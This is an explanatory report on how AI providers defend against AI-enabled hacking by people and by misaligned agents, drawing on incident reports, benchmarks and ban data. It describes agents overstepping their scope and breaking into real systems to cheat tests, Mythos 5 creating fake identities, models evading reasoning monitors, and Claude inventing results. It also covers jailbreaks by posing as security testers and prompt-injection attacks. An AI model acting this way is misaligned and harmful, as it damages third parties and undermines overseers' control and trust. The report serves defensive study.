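# Defending AI models against AI-enabled hacking by people and by misaligned agents

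## Two kinds of attacker and the points where a provider can stop them

AI-enabled hacking is the use of AI models to find flaws in software, break into computer networks and take data or control away from their owners. Models once served mainly as advisers to human hackers, but they can now do much of the work themselves. Providers (the companies that train models and either run them for others or release them) therefore face two problems. The first is human-directed misuse, in which a model hacks because a person wants it to. The second is the misaligned agent, which acts against what its developer and user intended without a person telling it to. A safeguard against one may not work against the other. For example, banning an account shuts a criminal out of a service but does not stop an agent that the provider is running in a test.

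### Agents, tools and intrusions

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that act independently in pursuit of complex goals, with limited human oversight. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and permissions. In a tool call, the model writes a command, such as a scan of a network address, and the harness runs it and returns the output as text. The model reads this output before writing its next command. A hard task can take hundreds of tool calls.

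A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent's commands run. It is meant to keep the agent from reaching other systems, usually by limiting the files and networks open to it. Siddik (2026) argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, that the sandbox matters as much as the model. A filter can stop one bad output, but it does not contain an agent that already has a working command line.

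Intrusions tend to follow a common sequence. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, gives a typical version. The attacker scans the target and gathers information about it (reconnaissance), gets into a first machine (initial access) and secures lasting access to it (foothold). The attacker then collects passwords and keys, gains administrator rights and moves to other machines. Finally, the attacker takes control of the whole network or, in espionage, copies the data out. Most of these steps resemble the daily work of system administrators and hired security testers, so a single command is hard to judge out of context.

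### Four ways an agent comes to attack

In the most familiar case, a person directs the model. The standard example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, reported in late 2025. AI did almost all of the hands-on work in that campaign.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming email, and one message tells it to forward the customer database. The model receives both its user's instructions and the attacker's as text, and may follow both. This is called prompt injection. Siddik collects success rates from several studies. In one, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded in about 24% of 1,054 cases. In another, attacks planted text in an agent's memory 98% of the time and got the agent to act on it 60% of the time. The studies used different agents and defences, so these rates are a poor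 guide to how vulnerable any particular product is.

Sometimes an agent hacks a system even though nobody wants it to, because the permitted way to complete its task is hard or blocked. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, the provider of the GPT models, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

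Finally, an agent may attack a real system that it assumes is part of an exercise. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents. According to Siddik, the models were working in another company's environment for capture-the-flag, a hacking exercise in which the goal is to retrieve a secret string. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the internet connection was live, and the models got into the systems of real organisations.

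An agent that oversteps to finish its task is difficult to distinguish from one that is mistaken about where it is. The commands can be identical, and both kinds of incident have arisen from hacking tests, where the agent's assignment is to attack systems. The difference is in what the model took to be true, and the evidence for that is mostly its own written reasoning, which may be incomplete. A test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began on 25 July 2026 shows the difficulty. According to OpenAI, the prompt described the agents as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, identified the networks in scope and listed several systems as out of scope. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6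 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models.

In that test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The fake identities look like a sign that the model knew it was doing something wrong, but an agent might also create them if it thought its world was invented and was playing the part of an attacker. Which explanation is right matters because accurate instructions and a closed network may be enough for a confused agent, whereas an agent that recognises a real victim and carries on needs different training or much stronger containment. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe, and partly because of incidents in cyber evaluations, it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low rather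 than very low".

### How capable the agents are

Much of the evidence on hacking skill comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real software flaws. It has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Often that input only crashes the program. The agent has to turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have, and prove that it works by retrieving a flag it could not otherwise reach. A second agent then reads the record of the run and checks that the exploit used the described flaw and not an easier one.

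In May 2026, with two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and no other model on more than 15. Wang and colleagues had disabled standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory, for these runs. When they switched the protections on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, so these older defences still stop most of the exploits, but far from all.

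The agents captured more flags than they had successes because some flags came through a flaw other than the one in the task. This was true of 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw would not work and looked for an entirely new way in.

Scores on ExploitGym rose quickly over the following months. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for that model, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The May results work out at 17% and 13%, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI ran its own set-up and reports the best score at any effort setting. Models could also score well because their training data described old flaws, so OpenAI built a test from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on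 it and Sol 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real systems of graded difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, the largest gain across the three test suites it ran.

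Writing an exploit is only one part of an intrusion. The best test of the whole sequence is a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent must take over from start to finish. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April range, and its builders did not deliberately plant any route to compromise. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

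Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the model's cyber safeguards, as testers commonly do to measure raw ability. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the first tool call, and the remaining runs never got past reconnaissance. How much of this skill the public can use therefore depends on the safeguards. Forecasts have not been much help in preparing for it. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months and cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, but newer models substantially exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

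### Where a provider can act

The owner of a network can patch it and watch it. Provider-side safeguards act earlier, on the model, the account or the service, and there are eight main places to put them:

- Training data: the provider can leave material about attacks out of what the model learns from, so that it has less skill to misuse.
- Refusal training: the provider can train the model to decline harmful requests.
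- Cyber classifiers: separate systems can read the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag or block hacking as it happens.
- Account checks and bans: the provider can shut out abusers and offer verified access, meaning looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- Harness and instructions: whoever sets up an agent can withhold dangerous tools, require approval for risky steps and state accurately which systems are in scope.
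- Sandbox: isolation can keep an agent's commands away from other people's machines, whatever the model tries.
- Monitoring: people or other models can follow an entire run, including the agent's written reasoning, and halt it.
- Custody of the weights: the provider can guard the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone who has them can run it without the provider's classifiers or account checks and can retrain it to stop refusing.

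Providers usually combine several of these measures. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations doing defensive work can apply for Mythos. This arrangement controls which people can use which capabilities, but it does little to stop an agent that starts hacking halfway through an innocent assignment, because the user may be exactly who they claim to be and the opening request contains nothing to refuse. In that case, the provider depends more on what the model has learned not to do, the sandbox and monitoring. However, OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning when testers instructed them to try.

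### Deterrence, and an attacker with nothing to lose

Some safeguards make an attack impossible, while others aim to discourage attackers from trying. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a work on nuclear strategy, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards. Joseph Nye applied the distinction to computer networks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Punishment is harder there because victims often can't identify the attacker quickly or confidently. Nye added entanglement, where the attack would also harm the attacker, and norms, which mean that some attacks would damage the attacker's reputation.

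In simplified form, a calculating attacker goes ahead when

p × V > c + q × L

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, c the cost of trying, q the chance that punishment follows and L the loss it would bring. Denial lowers p or raises c. Punishment raises q or L. For a criminal who rents a commercial model every term is real: refusals waste time, a ban costs an account, and an arrest costs a good deal more.

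An agent acting unasked has no account, money or liberty to lose, so it is not obvious what L could be. The provider can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but that deters only a model with some stake in continuing as it is, and such a stake would itself be a safety problem. Low scores for hacking during training, by contrast, change what the model tends to do, and need not work as a threat that it weighs when deciding whether to hack. A known hazard is that penalising only the hacking that graders notice also favours hacking that they miss.

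Denial transfers better, but a small p may not put an agent off, because trying again takes it very little effort. In the ExploitGym runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, while other agents reached the same judgement and began searching for a different flaw. A barrier that would discourage a person may only redirect an agent that keeps searching, in which case the barrier has to actually block the attack.

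There is some evidence of restraint that neither form of deterrence explains. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra did not try to get round an automatic reviewer that had rejected its actions, even though OpenAI had deliberately made the reviewer evadable and the task could not be finished any other way. Denial does not explain this restraint, because Astra could have evaded the reviewer, and the description of the test mentions no penalty for doing so. In Nye's scheme the restraint is closest to a norm, although the provider trained it into the model and concern for reputation does not enforce it. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the tests cannot establish whether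 the restraint would hold in situations the testers did not anticipate.

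## A state espionage campaign run through Claude Code, and a year of banned accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or give an exact count.

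### How people and Claude divided the work

Before the campaign began, people in the group built a framework around Claude Code. When an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to several Claude agents at once. The framework tracked the whole attack, while each agent received only its own job. The group wrote little malware, and the agents mostly ran ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software.

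Claude's refusal training should have stopped this. The operators got round it by posing as staff of security firms testing a client's defences. Giving Claude the work in small jobs also helped, because each job looked legitimate by itself.

In a typical intrusion described by Anthropic, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. After a person reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began mapping the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In a second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied password records, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its likely intelligence value. That took two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to take.

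People made only a few important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move to other machines, and decided which data to copy out and keep. Claude also kept detailed notes so that operators could resume a campaign after an interruption or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

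### What the 80 to 90% estimate measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the intrusions, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far more than people could type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. This is good evidence that software drove most of the activity, but it isn't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic did not publish how it reached its figure.

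A rough check against the timings in the two examples suggests that Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20% for the human share is, if anything, a little high for the period when an attack was running. A person who spends ten minutes on an intrusion that takes Claude an hour accounts for 14% of the total time, and one who spends two minutes on a four-hour intrusion accounts for less than 1%. The database example gives nearly the same range.

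Neither figure includes the preparation, which still required skilled people. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and that people had to do it. He also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

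Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything. In November 2025 Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but a year later the obstacle looks smaller. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which was fast and succeeded without human help, although it left conspicuous traces for investigators to find.

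### From a flag to a ban

A provider usually can't see inside a victim's network, but it can see what users ask its model to do. To catch a group like GTG-1002, it has to turn that information into decisions about accounts. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated flags: software looks for signs of hacking and brings suspicious accounts to analysts' attention. For GTG-1002, it was the sustained nature of the attack that eventually triggered detection. Anthropic's report gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the group had been at work by then.
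2. Investigation: analysts work out what the user is doing, to whom, and how serious it is. Anthropic needed ten days to map the full operation, and its analysts used Claude to get through the data.
3. Linking accounts: analysts look for details that connect an account to others or to a known group. OpenAI (2025) describes a case in which the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another, from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), malware developers gave themselves away by posting evidence of their work in a criminal Telegram channel.
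4. Bans: Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, over the same ten days. An early ban stops some harm, but it can also alert the rest of the group.
5. Warnings: also during those ten days, Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Warnings matter because a ban does not remove a hidden account from a victim's database or make a stolen password useless.
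6. New detectors: Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes of systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It gave no dates for this work.

The public report followed in November, about two months after detection. Ten days may be reasonable for an investigation of this size, but the intrusions in Anthropic's examples took hours. Investigation and bans can end a campaign and help victims recover. To prevent a particular break-in, a provider also needs a safeguard that acts on a request as it arrives, such as a real-time classifier.

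### Doubts about the evidence and the attribution

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's network addresses, that let other organisations look for the same attacker in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* identifies them as the chief omission. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the group's methods were all off-the-shelf, that existing products could already detect them, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

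Klein replied in the CyberScoop article that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them this way helps those partners but doesn't let anyone else check the account.

Other critics doubted that Claude had been so autonomous. The best-known article is Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* gives the sceptics' reasons. In their experience, agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and did little more for an attacker than hacking tools that had existed for decades. This has not held up as a general view of AI agents, since models took over whole simulated networks unaided in 2026. Jen Easterly, a former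 director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked narrower questions about this campaign, which later tests cannot settle: which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in, and where the model had failed.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess from outside. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. Office hours are easy to fake, so the main evidence is the overlaps, which Anthropic has not published. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the group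 as having a "likely China nexus", but its entry contains no separate evidence.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd because a Chinese state group could have used a private model, whereas Anthropic was likely to notice misuse of Claude. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Alternatively, Claude Code may have worked better than the other options, and the group may have accepted the risk of discovery.

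These doubts apply more to Anthropic's conclusion about who was making the requests than to its description of what Claude did, because Anthropic had direct access to the requests. The size of the damage is also uncertain. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number of targets.

### 832 banned accounts

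A single campaign reveals little about how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out banned accounts that had too little detail about the user's activity to analyse.

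Anthropic summarized each account's activity and picked out the methods described in the summary. It then matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attacks into tactics (aims, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways of achieving them). This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Most of the users wanted help preparing for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the 832 (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Guru and colleagues found that 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. Four in five users misused Claude Code, but they were no more dangerous on average than those who used the chat interface or connected their own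 software.

To compare the accounts, Anthropic gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero, and a user who built working malware but had no known victim would pose no risk. With addition, the account still scores points for the malware. As a result, the score measures how worried a provider should be but does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

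The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Users also turned somewhat more often to techniques that imply they were already inside a network. Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it did not use an unusual number of techniques. It used 30, against a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because its framework joined the techniques into a continuous attack. The user's skill was also a weak guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28. A detector that counts suspicious techniques or looks for signs of expertise could therefore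 miss the most serious users. Anthropic says it is developing signals for long autonomous sequences, which the ATT&CK catalogue does not yet include.

### What a sample of caught accounts cannot show

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% could mean that attackers became more dangerous. It could also mean that Anthropic became better at catching dangerous ones, or recorded their activity in more detail. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let h be the true share of medium- or higher-risk users among all malicious users, and let r be how many times likelier such a user is to end up in the sample than a low-risk user. The share s that appears in the sample then satisfies

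s / (1 − s) = r × h / (1 − h)

Between the two halves of the year, the left side rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of 2.5. A 2.5-fold improvement in r would explain the entire rise if h stayed the same. So would a 2.5-fold increase in the odds that a malicious user was medium risk or higher, if r stayed the same. Both may have contributed, and the sample is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

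Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and point to the growing use of AI inside networks as evidence of a real change. But better detection of that use would produce the same pattern. The scores also draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so if the classifiers changed during the year, similar behaviour might have scored differently in March 2026 than in March 2025.

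The sample doesn't count attackers who escaped notice, used other companies' models or ran a model themselves. It also doesn't show how many of the users would have managed just as well without AI. It is much better evidence about methods, since it shows that hundreds of people used a commercial model to write malware and at least 54 used one to move through networks.

### Whether bans deter attackers or only interrupt them

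Closing an account deters an attacker only if losing it costs more than the attack is worth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives some idea of how often that is true. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic presents them as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse. The main hacking cases were these:

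| Group | Operators, according to Anthropic | Reported reach | How a ban might affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Already automated its response to detection by security products |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Many companies and thousands of their customers | Used one stolen key for about three weeks |
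| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Keeps the exploits it has already built |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Switched automatically to victims' keys |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Ran for a month on stolen keys |

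GTG-20006 reveals the most about state-backed attackers. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with Russian intelligence. The group spied on Ukrainian officials, stole the complete development software for a drone vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group used AI at every stage, from building target lists to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and occasionally adjusted the automated workflows.

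The group's AI agents checked whether any security product had begun to detect its malware. If one had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the detection stopped, then prepared it for use again. Defenders normally hope that an attacker will need days of work to get around each new detection, but this system left the group with little to do. Anthropic does not report whether the group returned to Claude after losing its accounts. A group that treats detection as routine maintenance would probably treat a ban the same way, although accounts may be harder to replace than files.

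The evidence is more direct for attackers who use other people's accounts. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a provider's model, with the use billed to the key's owner. Attackers find keys that developers have accidentally left in public software, or steal them during break-ins. The hacktivist in GTG-50029 built a scanner to find exposed keys and rotated among them, so that the attack traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. When GTG-50020 broke into an AI company, its system began using the company's keys in place of its own. When a provider disables a stolen key, the legitimate customer loses service and the attacker switches to another key.

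For a calculating attacker, then, a ban makes trying only slightly harder or more expensive and adds little to the expected punishment. The attacker has to replace an account or a key, and if the key was stolen, somebody else was paying for its use. A ban could hurt more if it led to the attacker being identified. One of the GTG-10007 operators was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company, and a student with a career to protect has more to lose than an intelligence officer. But the punishment would then come from the police or an employer, and the provider can only tell them what it knows.

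Even so, criminals have some trouble getting access to Claude. They buy and sell stolen keys, and some get defrauded. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it connected customers to a different model and stole their credentials. Bans probably help push people into this market, where access is less reliable, though apparently not unreliable enough to deter the groups in the table.

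Some attacks move too fast for a ban to interrupt them. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token (a credential for software tools) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. An investigation that takes days can prevent later thefts, but it ends too late to stop thefts this fast. Attackers also keep what they made before the ban. GTG-10007's agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Those remain usable until the equipment makers fix the flaws. The group also saved its target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, so a new account could presumably continue where the old one stopped.

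All of these groups used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only misuse of them in the report was one attempt to copy a model's abilities through mass queries. Anthropic credits those models' strong cyber safeguards for this, though limited access to Mythos may also have helped, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which is some evidence that restricting access works. But the weaker models were enough for every intrusion in the table, so safeguards on only the strongest models would have prevented none of them.

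How much of an attack the AI ran on its own is also a poor measure of the harm done. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Automation let small groups attack more victims at lower cost, which makes more targets worth attacking, but it did not make each attack worse.

### What Google and OpenAI have reported

Google has seen attackers prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a China-linked group that tried to use a script to automatically register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. The script's makers say it can also get past bot checks. Another China-linked group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection, so losing one account hardly matters and each provider sees only a fraction of the activity.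 Google disables the accounts it finds and recommends that providers look for the pooling services' network patterns.

Google also identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal group developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a widely used administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have stopped a planned mass attack. It had no account to ban, because it did not think the criminals had used its Gemini models.

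By September, Google was describing attacks as fast as those by the ShinyHunters affiliates. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers broke into a cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. SecurityBrief US describes another intrusion, in which the attacker switched on AI services in the victim's cloud account and requested more computing power to run them, so the victim unknowingly provided the attacker's AI, as with stolen keys.

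OpenAI's 2026 reports are less useful on hacking. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mainly concern scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that produced political comments and images. The accounts' users probably operated from China, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and used VPNs (services that can disguise a user's location) to get access.

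OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) records the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia and appeared to use ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. A user who disappears from one provider's records may therefore have given up, opened a new account or gone to a competitor, and a provider acting alone cannot easily tell which.

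Some systems no longer need the provider by the time it bans the account. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this had no effect on the finished platform because it ran on local models on its owner's premises.

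## Real-time blocking of hacking requests in Claude and GPT models

Investigations and bans are too slow to stop the fastest thefts, so a provider also has to judge each request as it arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this on their strongest public models, using refusal training and automated detection.

### One request, from prompt to fallback

If a user asks Claude Fable to turn a crash in a web server program into an exploit that takes control of the server, the model itself may decline. During refusal training, developers reward a model for turning down harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, which builds this tendency into its weights. But the model has little except the conversation to go on, so a false story can mislead it, as GTG-1002's did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the underlying model accepts unverifiable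 claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers that work whether or not the model would refuse the request. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Fable's probe screens all traffic. It should add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

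The probe sends anything that looks related to hacking to a second classifier, a separate language model. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. As an invented example, suppose the probe sends on 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones, and the second classifier blocks 96% of the malicious requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they would block about 95% of malicious requests (0.99 × 0.96) and only 0.1% of harmless ones (0.02 × 0.05). The second classifier, which is slower and more expensive, would read only about one request in fifty.

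Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges it had collected, variants of them that imitate jailbreaks (prompts or software designed to get around a model's safeguards), and attacks generated by its own automated attackers. Long agent tasks make up much of the data because they make large-scale abuse possible.

The classifiers check both the model's inputs and its outputs in real time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Checking outputs matters most for agents, because a user may type one vague instruction and the model then writes hundreds of commands.

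If the system flags the server request, the user usually still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with looser safeguards. Switching models hinders an attacker more on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the June release, compares the two models with their safeguards off. In 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model behind Fable 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 8.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for finding flaws in open-source programs, where the stronger model caused at least a crash in 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

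The fallback therefore removes most of the model's skill at writing exploits but much less of its skill at finding flaws. It can also be the system's weak point. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a commentary on the September release, paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack evaluations ran on the fallback model. Attackers can also do a lot with a weaker model, as the intrusions in Anthropic's September threat report showed.

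### What each provider blocks and allows

Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. In July Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are trained to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, evading security software, copying out stolen data | Block |
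| High-risk dual use | Hired security testing, writing exploits, moving between machines in a network | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

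The prohibited category covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Some of it has legitimate uses (defenders regularly practise evading their own security software), but Anthropic blocks it because of the potential harm. In the high-risk category, a hired tester differs from an intruder in having permission from the target's owner. The conversation can't prove that permission, so Anthropic blocks both in Fable. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers cover some of what they leave out.

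Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests in the low-risk category so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and a request must look clearly safe to be allowed. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

Anthropic has since changed its rule on finding flaws. It lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. The reasoning is that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. But an attacker who finds a flaw there still needs an exploit, and Fable 5.1 is supposed to block requests to write one.

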